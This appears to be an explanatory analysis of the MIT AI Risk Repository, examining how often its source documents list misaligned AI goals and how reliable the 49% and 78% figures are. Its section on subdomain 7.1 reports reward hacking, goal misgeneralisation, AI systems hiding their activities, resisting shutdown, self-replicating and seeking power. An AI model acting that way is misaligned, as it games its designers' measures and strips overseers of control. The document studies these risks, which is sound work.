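# How often misaligned AI goals appear in the documents of the MIT AI Risk Repository

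## What the repository counts, and what it files under misaligned goals

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of AI risks that researchers at MIT and elsewhere have collected from published classifications. Its 2026 edition draws on 74 of these documents. Of the documents, 78% list at least one risk in the repository's domain 7, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", and 49% list at least one in subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Of the individual risks, 26% fall in domain 7 and 7% in subdomain 7.1. All four figures come from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026).

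The 49% is a percentage of documents and the 7% is a percentage of risks, so they do not contradict each other. Domain 7 is not another name for misaligned AI.

### Who built it, and from what

Peter Slattery of FutureTech, a research group at MIT, leads the project. The co-authors come from MIT, the University of Queensland, the Future of Life Institute, KU Leuven and Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the work.

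The MIT AI Risk Repository was created to address inconsistent vocabulary. People who write lists of AI risks use one word for different dangers and different words for the same danger. For example, "privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Counting how often a risk comes up across these lists requires first sorting their contents into common categories.

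*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) first appeared as a preprint in August 2024, with 777 risks from 43 documents. The last of three later updates added nine documents in December 2025, bringing the total to 74 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). The journal *Patterns* published the paper in March 2026, by which time the database held 1,725 risks. The figure for domain 7 has barely changed since the first edition, for which the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gave it as 76% of documents.

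The first 43 documents came from a systematic search. In April 2024 the team queried an academic index and several preprint servers, followed citations in both directions, and asked experts what they had missed. The search produced 17,288 records. The other 31 documents were added later on recommendation. To qualify, a document had to propose its own structured classification of AI risks and apply to more than one industry or place. The team excluded documents in languages other than English and documents about a single kind of risk. The second exclusion seems not to have been applied strictly, since a survey devoted to AI alignment is among the 74.

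The selected documents include 25 peer-reviewed articles, 26 preprints, 8 conference papers and 15 reports, nearly all from after 2020. Among them are a report by the insurer Allianz, an ethics framework for the United Nations, a safety framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee, and papers from Google DeepMind and many universities.

### From document to percentage

Five of the repository's authors went through the documents and copied the name, description and page number of each risk category and subcategory into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording. Each category or subcategory they extracted is a risk entry, so both a broad heading such as "Privacy risks" and a narrower item about leaks of sensitive information can be entries.

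One reviewer then codes each entry, assigning it to the subdomain they judge to fit best. The repository has 24 subdomains, grouped into seven domains. The team could place 1,506 of the 1,725 entries. The rest gave too little detail or did not describe a risk. A separate set of codes, the Causal Taxonomy, covers whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it happens before or after the system's release.

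*Document coverage* is the percentage of source documents with at least one entry coded under a given domain or subdomain. *Share of entries* is the percentage of all coded entries that fall under that domain or subdomain.

Suppose the repository held only three documents. Document A has two risk entries, one of them in 7.1. Document B has three entries, none in 7.1. Document C has five, one of them in 7.1. Two of the three documents include misaligned goals, so document coverage is 67%. Two of the ten entries are in 7.1, so the share of entries is 20%. If Document C were more detailed and split its one misalignment category into eleven, it would have 15 entries, and 12 of the repository's 20 entries would be in 7.1. The share of entries would triple to 60%, but document coverage would stay at 67% because Document C already had an entry in 7.1.

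Real documents differ about this much in length. By the project's rounded figures, the nine documents it added in April 2025 contributed about 600 entries, and the nine it added in December 2025 contributed about 200. The April batch is an eighth of the documents but roughly a third of the entries. In domain 7, lack of transparency and multi-agent risks each make up 3% of entries, but 30% of documents discuss lack of transparency and only 7% discuss multi-agent risks. Evidently, a few documents discuss multi-agent risks at length.

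Document coverage is the better measure of how many documents raise a risk at all, but it ignores how much attention they give it. One line in a long government report counts the same as a whole treatise. The share of entries does reflect detail, but it also depends on how finely an author divides a topic. About 105 of the coded entries (7%) are on misaligned goals, and about 390 (26%) are in domain 7 as a whole.

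### What goes into subdomain 7.1

Slattery and colleagues define the subdomain as covering AI systems whose behaviour goes against ethical standards or against what people want or value, particularly the people who design or use those systems. They add that humans may introduce the misalignment during design and development, and that a misaligned system may use dangerous capabilities, such as manipulation or deception, to gain power, spread copies of itself or reach other goals.

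The definition has two versions. On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes misaligned behaviour as resulting *from* the use of dangerous capabilities, while the paper describes it as leading *to* their use. The paper's version is safer to quote because it agrees with the paper's longer account of the subdomain, in which the misaligned goal comes first and the system uses its capabilities to pursue it.

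Four ideas recur under this heading, and reading the entries is the best way to understand them. PromptRiskDB, an outside website, reprints entries from the database with their codes.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the designers' chosen measure without doing what they wanted. For instance, an AI agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. In their 2024 catalogue of risk sources and countermeasures for general-purpose AI, Gipiškis and colleagues list a closely related problem, specification gaming, in which the system finds "an easier unintended way to accomplish the objective", according to the text on PromptRiskDB. They attribute it to a badly specified task, not to the learning algorithm.

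Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. The PromptRiskDB entry on it comes from Ji and colleagues' survey *AI Alignment* (2023), which gives the example of CoinRun, a simple platform game. The coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved it, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. The agent had learned to reach the end of the level, which worked as well during training as learning to get the coin.

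Resisting shutdown covers anything a system does to stop people from switching it off. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI file it under "active loss of control" in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). PromptRiskDB's version of the entry describes systems that undermine human control by "obscuring their activities or resisting shutdown attempts", and also covers self-replication and competition with humans for control.

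Seeking power means acquiring money, energy or influence because these help with almost any goal. Gabriel and colleagues, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), explain how this could happen without anyone intending it, in an entry that PromptRiskDB reprints at length. Suppose an assistant considers many plans, predicts what each would lead to, and carries out the one that scores best on some metric M. Training can favour this kind of planning because it is generally useful and because high scores on M correlate with good performance on the training objective. The danger arises only if more resources would always raise M and M differs a lot from how humans would judge the outcome. The plan that scores best may well then be one that gathers resources at people's expense. Gabriel and colleagues say this may be a useful approximation of how real systems reason on some tasks, but they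 do not claim it is exact.

Other entries are much broader. In *A survey of the potential long-term impacts of AI* (2022), Clarke and Whittlestone worry that "advanced AI systems whose goals and values are different from those of humans" could take control of the future, in PromptRiskDB's wording. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), led by Yoshua Bengio, has an entry on scenarios in which society can no longer constrain some AI agents. That entry, also on PromptRiskDB, attributes the danger partly to the AI's own goals and partly to social pressure on people to delegate decisions.

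Subdomain 7.1 thus includes entries about both an agent that runs past a coin in a video game and the permanent loss of human control over the future. One entry of either kind is enough to include a document in the 49%, so that figure is not the percentage of documents that warn of an AI takeover.

### The rest of domain 7

Five other subdomains make up the remainder of the domain:

- 7.2, AI possessing dangerous capabilities: skills such as deception, hacking or weapons development that could cause mass harm, whether a malicious person or a misaligned system uses them.
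- 7.3, lack of capability or robustness: systems that do their job badly or unreliably, for example in conditions that their training did not cover.
- 7.4, lack of transparency or interpretability: decisions that nobody can explain, which makes errors hard to find and responsibility hard to assign.
- 7.5, AI welfare and rights: the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. Here the possible victim is the AI.
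- 7.6, multi-agent risks: several AI systems that interact and end up in conflict, in collusion or in a chain of failures.

The history of the taxonomy explains much of this variety. Slattery and colleagues began with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. It had six areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use, but none for failures of the AI system itself. When the team tried to sort their entries into those six, risks related to system safety, failures and limitations were among the most common that didn't fit, so the team added a seventh domain for them. They also put AI welfare there, reasoning that "safety" could also cover the safety of AI systems from humans. Subdomain 7.1 at first included dangerous capabilities, but the team later moved those into 7.2 to separate how a system behaves from what it can do.

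A document can therefore count towards the 78% without a single entry on misaligned goals. Shevlane and colleagues' *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) counts through dangerous capabilities alone. The first AI Safety Benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons (2024) counts through lack of capability or robustness, Kumar and Singh's review of ethical issues in AI development (2023) through lack of transparency, and Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) through multi-agent risks. Since 78% of documents raise something in domain 7 but only 49% have an entry in 7.1, more than a third of the documents that raise anything in domain 7 have no entry in 7.1. Nearly three quarters of the entries in domain 7 are outside 7.1.

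The largest subdomain in domain 7, on either measure, is lack of capability or robustness, which is close to the opposite of misalignment. The repository codes a risk as "intentional" when it is the expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which requires no malice or consciousness. Of the entries on misaligned goals, 52% are coded intentional and 14% unintentional, compared with 5% and 72% of the entries on lack of capability or robustness. Most of these capability and robustness entries concern systems that fail at what people built them to do, such as a hospital scheduling tool that handles questions of fairness badly. The 78% figure includes such failures, so it overstates concern about AI with goals of its own.

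## How to check the 49% figure

Readers can check the 49% figure by counting crosses in a grid in the supplement to Slattery and colleagues' 2026 paper. The grid has a row for each source document and a column for each subdomain. A cross means that the document has at least one risk entry in that subdomain. The column for subdomain 7.1 has 35 crosses.

### What to divide by

The 49% figure is 35 out of 72 documents (48.6%). The grid has 74 rows, but the team left two empty ones out of the percentages because it found no risks it could code in those documents. They are a report by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation on a credit-risk model (2023) and Sharma's *Benefits or concerns of AI* (2024). Including them would give 47%.

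The same method works for domain 7. Fifty-six of the 72 documents (77.8%) have a cross in at least one of the subdomains 7.1 to 7.6. The team assigned some entries to a domain without choosing a subdomain, so counting by subdomain could miss some documents. A separate grid for the seven domains has the same 56 documents under domain 7, so this count missed none.

Each row of the subdomain grid ends with the number of subdomains the document covers. Anyone counting from a copied or machine-read version can compare the crosses in each row with this total to see whether the conversion dropped any.

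However, the published percentages come from a separate summary table, and they can't have been calculated out of 72 documents. The table gives 52% for human-computer interaction, for example, but 37 of 72 is 51% and 38 of 72 is 53%. No whole number of documents out of 72 rounds to the 77% for socioeconomic and environmental harms or the 34% for loss of human agency either. Every document percentage in the table fits a total of 73. If the team divided by 73, then 49% means 36 documents and 78% means 57, in each case one more than the grid has.

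It is unclear where the extra document comes from. Perhaps the team made the summary table from a slightly different version of its spreadsheet. It looks like a slip, and there are others nearby. The supplement gives 70 of 74 documents as 93%, but the correct figure is 95% (70 of 75 would be 93%). The grid has 39 documents for lack of capability or robustness, which is 54% of 72, but the summary table has 56%, a difference of one or two documents.

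The uncertainty for misaligned goals is small. If 35 or 36 of the 72 to 74 documents include them, coverage is between 47% and 50%. "About half" is a safe description, but the gap between 49% and half is too small to support any conclusion.

Readers can get the exact number from the database, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative offers as a spreadsheet to copy. They can filter for subdomain 7.1 and count the different document titles, since counting rows would give the number of risk entries. It helps to record the date of the copy because the team keeps adding documents. The website lists fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks as 4.3, while the paper has them the other way round, so it is safer to filter by a subdomain's name than by its number.

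### Which edition a figure comes from

Three sets of percentages are in circulation. Those for 2024 come from Slattery and colleagues' first preprint, and the others from their later versions.

| Edition | Source documents (with codable risks) | Document coverage, domain 7 | Document coverage, 7.1 | Share of entries, domain 7 | Share of entries, 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 (41) | 76% | 46% | 24% | 8% |
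| April 2025 | 65 (63) | 75% | 48% | 26% | 7% |
| March 2026 | 74 (72) | 78% | 49% | 26% | 7% |

The 2026 grid also reproduces the older figures, because its rows follow the order in which documents were added to the repository. The first 43 rows have 19 crosses under 7.1, or 46% of 41 documents. The first 65 rows have 30, or 48% of 63. The Domain 7 counts also match, at 31 of 41 and 47 of 63. This is a good reason to trust the grid over the 2026 summary table where they differ.

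Document coverage of misaligned goals rose by three points between 2024 and 2026, while the share of entries fell by one point. Neither change is evidence of a trend in the field. Coverage rose because 16 of the 31 documents added after the first edition have an entry in 7.1, compared with 19 of the original 41. If 14 of the additions had one instead of 16, coverage would have stayed at 46%. The additions are also not all new, since they include Everitt and colleagues' *AGI Safety Literature Review*, which dates from 2018.

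The team also added a subdomain for multi-agent risks to the 23 in the 2024 edition. Hammond and colleagues' report on those risks counts towards domain 7 only through the new subdomain. Without that subdomain, domain 7 would have 55 of 72 documents, or 76%, the same share as in 2024.

The 2024 and April 2025 editions are easy to mix up because 76% appears in both. In the 2024 edition, it is the coverage of domain 7. In the April 2025 edition, it is the coverage of socioeconomic and environmental harms, and domain 7 has 75%. Naming the edition when quoting any of these numbers avoids confusion.

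### How an entry gets into 7.1

The count's accuracy depends on how well the coders classified each risk. Many risks fit more than one subdomain. For example, AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or misuse. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, but each entry gets only one subdomain. The coders also relied on each document's wording and tried not to infer what its authors might have meant.

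These rules are sensible for a database because they stop one entry from appearing in several places. But they also mean that a document gets no cross under 7.1 if it mentions misaligned goals only in passing, within an entry about something else.

Reviewers coded alone and discussed entries with the team when that seemed useful. Alexander Saeri did all of the subdomain coding for the first edition, in batches of 100, 100 and 577 entries, and the team revised the categories along the way. One coder is probably more consistent than several, but there is no way to tell how often a second coder would have agreed with him.

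The paper reports that reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records in one test and on all records in another. Those tests covered which documents to include, not which subdomain an entry belongs in. The team has not formally studied whether outsiders can sort risks reliably with its taxonomy, and it recommends such a study. It also says that coding every entry twice would reduce the risk of error.

Each document that a second coder added or removed would change the figure by 1.4 percentage points. To bring coverage above 60%, they would have to find misaligned goals in nine more documents. To bring it below 40%, they would have to remove all the 7.1 entries from seven, which seems easier. The 35 documents have about 105 such entries, an average of three each, so quite a few documents probably have only one and would drop out if a coder moved it. The 219 entries that the team could not code matter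 less, because they could raise coverage only if they were about misaligned goals and came from documents not already counted.

Shevlane and colleagues' *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) is a useful test of the rules because it has no cross under 7.1, although most readers would say that it is partly about misaligned AI. The paper argues that developers should find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. It calls tests of that inclination "alignment evaluations". Google DeepMind (2023), where Shevlane worked, wrote when it announced the paper that models "might take harmful actions even without anybody intending this" because of "failures of alignment".

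This is probably because the items the paper lists separately are capabilities, such as hacking, deception, political strategy and self-proliferation. The coders filed them under 7.2, dangerous capabilities, and put at least one entry under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. An alignment evaluation is a test, not a risk, so the coders probably found nothing there to file.

Under the repository's rules, it is correct to exclude this paper from the 49%, because its discussion of misalignment is not in its list of risks. But in their long description of subdomain 7.1, Slattery and colleagues cite the paper on how a misaligned system might use dangerous capabilities. The 49% therefore leaves out at least one document that discusses misalignment at some length.

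Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks to whole societies, may be another case. It has no cross under 7.1, although Stuart Russell is one of the best-known writers on misaligned AI. The repository classified the paper's entries under cyberattacks and weapons, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. Judging whether that is fair would require rereading each entry.

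### Counting dangerous capabilities too

Subdomain 7.1 included dangerous capabilities until the team split them off into 7.2. Recombining the two barely changes document coverage, because 17 of the 19 documents with an entry in 7.2 also have one in 7.1. The exceptions are *Model evaluation for extreme risks* and Schnitzer and colleagues' *AI Hazard Management* (2024). Counting documents with an entry in either subdomain gives 37 of 72, or 51%.

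Dangerous capabilities make up another 5% of entries, so counting them with misaligned goals raises the share of entries from 7% to about 12%. Where to draw the line between a system's goals and its capabilities is therefore a real problem for anyone quoting that share, but it hardly affects the 49%.

Readers can also check the figure without relying on the subdomains by using the Causal Taxonomy, the repository's codes for cause and intent. The repository's concept of intentional harm by an AI system is fairly close to the idea of an AI with goals of its own.

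Entries of this kind about AI systems already in use make up 5% of the database. Another 3% cover more than one stage or don't specify one. For systems still in development, the paper reports only that the share is below 2%. The total is roughly 8% to 10% of entries, compared with 7% for subdomain 7.1.

The totals are similar, but the entries they count only partly overlap. In 7.1, 51% of entries describe harm that an AI causes intentionally. Another 17% name the AI as the cause but leave its intent unclear, and the rest involve unintended harm by an AI, human causes, or causes that are mixed or vague. Among entries on dangerous capabilities, 67% describe intentional harm by an AI. Multiplying these percentages by each subdomain's share of entries gives about 3.5 percentage points for each subdomain, which together make up most of the 8% to 10%. This measure includes *Model evaluation for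 extreme risks* because all its coded causes are AI systems and all its coded harms are intentional.

This is weaker support than a second team's coding would be, because the same researchers coded the same entries. It also checks only the 7%, not the 49%, because the paper does not report how many documents contain an entry of this kind. Anyone with the spreadsheet could find that number by filtering for both codes and counting the titles.

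### Why 78% is the wrong figure for misalignment

Of the 56 documents that raise anything in domain 7, 35 have an entry on misaligned goals and 21 do not. Fifteen of those 21, including IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), have an entry on lack of capability or robustness. Four more are in the domain only because they discuss lack of transparency. The other two are *Model evaluation for extreme risks* and Hammond and colleagues' report.

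Anyone who says 78% of the documents are concerned with misaligned AI is counting all 21, which makes the figure 60% too high. It is still too high under a generous definition that counts dangerous capabilities as misalignment, because 19 of the 56 documents don't qualify.

An accurate sentence would be: "In the 2026 edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository, about half of the source documents (49%) list at least one risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values." Any mention of the 78% figure should give the domain's full name, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", because shortening it to "AI safety" makes the figure easy to misread.

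## How misaligned goals compare with other harms

Misaligned goals are among the more common risks in the repository, but five of the 24 subdomains appear in more source documents. The most common, unfair discrimination, appears in 63% of the documents, and the average subdomain appears in 35%.

The table below compares misaligned goals with twelve other subdomains. The percentages come from the summary table in the supplement to Slattery and colleagues' 2026 paper. The last column is the number of risk entries in a subdomain divided by the number of documents with at least one such entry. Its values are ranges because the published percentages are whole numbers.

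| Subdomain | Document coverage | Share of entries | Entries per document that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% | 1.8–2.2 |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% | 1.6–1.9 |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 56% | 5% | 1.7–2.1 |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% | 2.8–3.2 |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | 6% | 2.2–2.7 |
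| **7.1 Misaligned goals** | **49%** | **7%** | **2.7–3.2** |
| 6.2 Inequality and job quality | 44% | 4% | 1.6–2.2 |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 38% | 4% | 1.9–2.5 |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 37% | 3% | 1.4–2.0 |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 34% | 7% | 3.9–4.7 |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 8% | 4.7–5.5 |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% | 7–11 |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% | – |

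Misaligned goals rank sixth by document coverage. They tie for third with security vulnerabilities by share of entries, behind toxic content and lack of robustness.

Misaligned goals rank sixth, but their position is not very secure. In the supplement's grid of documents and subdomains, 36 documents have an entry on disinformation and surveillance, 35 on misaligned goals and 31 on inequality and jobs. Two more documents would move misaligned goals up to fifth, and so would merging them with dangerous capabilities, as an early draft of the taxonomy did. They would have to lose five documents to fall to seventh.

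For the same reason, whether a subdomain passes 50% matters little. Slattery and colleagues list five subdomains as mentioned by more than half of the documents, and misaligned goals narrowly miss that list. But in the grid, exactly half of the documents mention disinformation, the last of the five.

These ranks show how often lists of risks include a danger, not how serious it is. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged seriousness separately.

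### Entries per document

Misaligned goals rank higher by entries than by documents because the documents that include them tend to list several kinds, with an average of about three entries per document. Unfair discrimination averages about two (about 90 entries in 45 documents), and toxic content averages about five (about 120 entries in 24 documents).

These percentages are rounded, so a published 7% could be anything from 6.5% to 7.5%, or from 98 to 113 entries. The gap between misaligned goals and discrimination is too large for rounding to explain, but the gap with disinformation could be close to zero.

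As with the share of entries, a high number here mostly means that authors divide the subject finely. The repository's definition of toxic content includes hate speech, violence, extremism, illegal acts, child sexual abuse material and profanity. An author who lists these separately contributes six entries, while an author who writes "harmful content" contributes one but may be just as worried.

Entries on multi-agent risks are the most concentrated. Only five documents have any, but those five average somewhere between seven and eleven each, as one would expect of a subject that has a few specialists and that most general lists leave out. Most general lists include discrimination, but usually give it only a line or two. Misaligned goals are in between, appearing in fewer documents than discrimination but in more detail.

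### The seven domains

Slattery and colleagues' table puts domain 7, AI system safety, failures and limitations, at 78% of documents. Their supplement calls socioeconomic and environmental harm the most common domain, at 77%, but gives the 78% figure for domain 7 in the next sentence. The claim is probably left over from the April 2025 edition, in which socioeconomic harm led domain 7 by 76% to 75%.

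Domain 7 and socioeconomic harm are in practice equally common, with 56 documents each in the supplement's grid for domains. Which of them leads has also changed from edition to edition. For the first edition, in 2024, MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, reported that 76% of documents covered domain 7 and 73% covered socioeconomic harm. The two differ clearly only in their share of entries, which is 26% for domain 7 and 19% for socioeconomic harm.

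Malicious use follows, appearing in 73% of documents, then discrimination and toxicity (70%), privacy and security (67%), and human-computer interaction (52%). The misinformation domain is last at 47%, slightly less than the single subdomain of misaligned goals.

That comparison partly reflects how much the team included in each domain, which makes it less striking. The misinformation domain has only two subdomains and covers falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, while deliberate disinformation goes under malicious use. Domain 7 and socioeconomic harm have six subdomains each, so a document has more ways to count towards them.

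### Which documents include misaligned goals

A document's title is a good guide to whether it has an entry on misaligned goals. Thirteen of the 72 documents have titles that mention advanced or frontier AI, artificial general intelligence, or catastrophic, extreme or existential risk, and eleven of them have such an entry. The exceptions are *Model evaluation for extreme risks* and Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks.

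Another 22 titles mention generative AI, language models, chatbots or ChatGPT. Only six of those documents have an entry on misaligned goals. Eighteen of the remaining 37 documents have one.

Sorting by title is crude, but the difference between 11 of 13 and 6 of 22 is large. This is probably because writers on chatbots ask what a chatbot might say and how people might misuse it, while writers on future systems also ask what those systems might do unprompted. A document's subject doesn't determine whether it has an entry, though, since Anwar and colleagues' *Foundational challenges in assuring alignment and safety of large language models* (2024) is about language models and has one.

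Reviews of advanced AI that governments wrote or commissioned fit the pattern. The international scientific reports led by Yoshua Bengio in 2024 and 2025 both have an entry, as do two British papers from 2023: the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*.

The safety framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also has an entry on misaligned goals, although its title doesn't mention advanced AI. PromptRiskDB's copy lists the entry under ethical risks as "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" and codes it as harm that an AI causes intentionally after release.

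Four benchmarks (standard sets of tests for AI models) in the repository have no entry on misaligned goals, though all four have entries on toxic content and on false information. They are the 2024 and 2025 versions of the MLCommons safety benchmark, *SafetyBench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2023). These benchmarks need categories that testers can check by giving a model a prompt and grading the answer, and a hidden goal is hard to test that way.

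Two taxonomies built from real incidents also leave out misaligned goals. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, Li and colleagues (2025) based theirs on 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, and Stanley and Lettie (2024) of MITRE, an American research organisation, based theirs on 135 incidents with chatbots. Li and colleagues' taxonomy has entries in 15 of the 24 subdomains, but neither taxonomy has one in 7.1, the subdomain for misaligned goals. Such taxonomies can include only what people had already noticed and reported.

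Whether a document has an entry on misaligned goals seems to depend more on its purpose than on the views of the organisation behind it. Google DeepMind is the most common affiliation in the repository, with six documents, but only two of them have such an entry: Gabriel and colleagues' *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* and a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues on evaluating generative AI. There are none in two earlier taxonomies by Weidinger's group or in a 2024 paper by Marchal and colleagues on how people misuse generative AI.

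### Omissions that may come from the coding

Some broad documents also lack a cross under 7.1, and a narrow purpose is a weaker explanation for these. Ten documents have entries in 14 or more subdomains, and eight of them include misaligned goals. The other two are Li and colleagues' study of incidents and IBM's *AI Risk Atlas*, which has entries in 16 subdomains. Misaligned goals are also missing from the 2024 generative AI profile by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has entries in ten subdomains, and from *AI risk categorization decoded* (Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which has entries in eleven. The latter draws its categories from government regulations and company policies.

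A document can discuss misaligned goals without having a cross for them in the grid. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* discusses misalignment at length but has no cross for it. Stahl and Eke's *The ethics of ChatGPT* (2024) may be a similar case. Slattery and colleagues cite it twice in their description of 7.1, once on systems that resist shutdown and once on systems that manipulate people, but its only crosses are for the devaluation of human effort and for environmental harm. Either the coders missed something or the citations are a mistake.

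IBM and Zeng and colleagues both have entries in subdomain 5.2, loss of human agency and autonomy. Its definition includes AI systems whose decisions "diminish human control", so a coder who had to choose one subdomain could reasonably have put a category about uncontrollable AI there. Readers can check the entries in the database to see whether this happened.

NIST's omission looks more likely to be real. The profile has no entries under dangerous capabilities, lack of robustness or 5.2, which are the most likely places for a misplaced entry. Its only cross in domain 7 is for lack of transparency. Reading the profile itself would still be a better test.

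Mistakes of this kind could raise the 49% to at most 64%. Eleven documents have an entry in 5.2 but none in 7.1, and if all of them described misaligned goals, coverage would be 46 of 72 documents. That is very unlikely, because 5.2 also covers people who hand over everyday decisions to AI and lose the habit of thinking for themselves.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has also applied the 24 subdomains to AGORA, a dataset of AI governance documents. Misaligned goals are in neither the top five nor the bottom five subdomains by number of AGORA documents that cover them. Robustness and privacy are near the top in both datasets, and AI welfare and multi-agent risks are at the bottom in both. But security vulnerabilities and governance failure are also in AGORA's top five, while only 34% and 27% of the repository's documents mention them. The ranking of risks evidently depends on who writes the documents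 and why.

### Year of publication

Older documents include misaligned goals more often.

| Year of publication | Documents with an entry in 7.1 | All documents with codable risks | Document coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 11 | 16 | 69% |
| 2023 | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| 2024 | 9 | 20 | 45% |
| 2025 | 5 | 11 | 45% |

Many authors turned to the problems of chatbots after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but this doesn't explain the drop in attention to misaligned AI very well. Without the 22 documents whose titles mention generative AI, language models, chatbots or ChatGPT, misaligned goals appear in 11 of 14 documents up to 2022 and 18 of 36 afterwards. Both percentages are higher than when those documents are included, and the gap between them is about as wide.

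The gap may also be due to chance. From 2023 on, 24 of 56 documents (43%) have an entry, compared with 69% before. If the year of publication made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. That calculation treats the documents as a random sample, which they aren't. The early group includes Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI* (2016) and Everitt and colleagues' review of the safety of artificial general intelligence (2018), whose subjects make an entry almost certain. If coders moved three of the eleven early documents with an entry out of 7.1, the share up to 2022 would fall to 50%.

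Differences between the later years are even less meaningful. For two of the documents added in December 2025, the grid gives 2025 as the publication year, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's announcement gives 2024. With the announcement's dates, the counts become 10 of 22 for 2024 and 4 of 9 for 2025.

The direction of the trend depends on how the documents are ordered. Coverage rose slightly from edition to edition, which follows the order in which the team added documents, but it falls when the documents are sorted by publication year.

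## What the counts show about the field's emphasis

The 49% figure shows that broad lists of AI risks include misaligned goals more often than most other risks. It doesn't show whether the AI field emphasises or neglects misaligned goals. To judge that, one would also need to know which documents the team left out and how seriously authors take the risks they list.

### Which documents are in the sample

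The rule against papers on a single kind of risk excludes papers solely about unfair decision-making or solely about reward hacking. Most specialist research on fairness and alignment is therefore outside the sample, and the 49% does not measure how much of either exists. Slattery and colleagues added this rule after registering their plan for the review, to keep only the most relevant documents.

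The repository still includes Ji and colleagues' alignment survey and Anwar and colleagues' research agenda, which has 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions on aligning language models, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Both have entries on misaligned goals. Without these two documents, 33 of 70 (47%) would have such entries.

Nobody knows how the figure would change with non-English documents, which the team lacked the resources to find and translate.

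Of the 74 documents, 40 were recommended by experts, by people whose work was already in the repository, or through a public form on its website. The database search found 21 and citations led to another 13. People tend to recommend work from their own circles, which could have biased the sample. The effect on how often misaligned goals appear looks small, since documents added after the first edition have an entry on such goals only slightly more often than the original ones. Half of the first 44 later recommendations qualified but only 9 of the next 78 did, so there may be few qualifying documents left to find.

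Laura Weidinger's group produced three of the documents, and the teams behind the international reports and the MLCommons benchmark produced two each. If we counted each of these teams once, and counted a team as covering misaligned goals when any of its documents had an entry on them, coverage would be 34 of 68, or 50%.

The starting taxonomy, which had no category for failures of the AI system itself, could have had a larger effect. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from an existing framework affects how people see and sort later material. Coders who begin with six categories for other harms will probably put some borderline entries in them, which would make the 49% slightly too low.

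Coefficient Giving, which funded the paper, supports a lot of work on catastrophic risks from AI, so some readers may be suspicious of its influence. Slattery and colleagues write that it had "no role in the design, collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data". The paper also declares that two of its authors work for Harmony Intelligence, which evaluates AI risks. The gaps the paper points out are AI welfare and multi-agent risks, not misaligned goals.

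Even with a perfect sample, the count would not show how deeply each document discusses a risk. Slattery and colleagues also say that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. Authors may list a risk because they think it is urgent, because earlier lists included it, or because they want to be complete.

### How experts rated the same risks

A survey by some of the same researchers gives better evidence of how serious the risks are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the repository's 24 subdomains. The survey was a Delphi study with three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. After each round, the experts saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own.

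Each expert rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments take no extra measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

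The table has the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, followed by misaligned goals.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
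| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| **Misaligned goals** | 3.44 or lower | about 17% | 9% |

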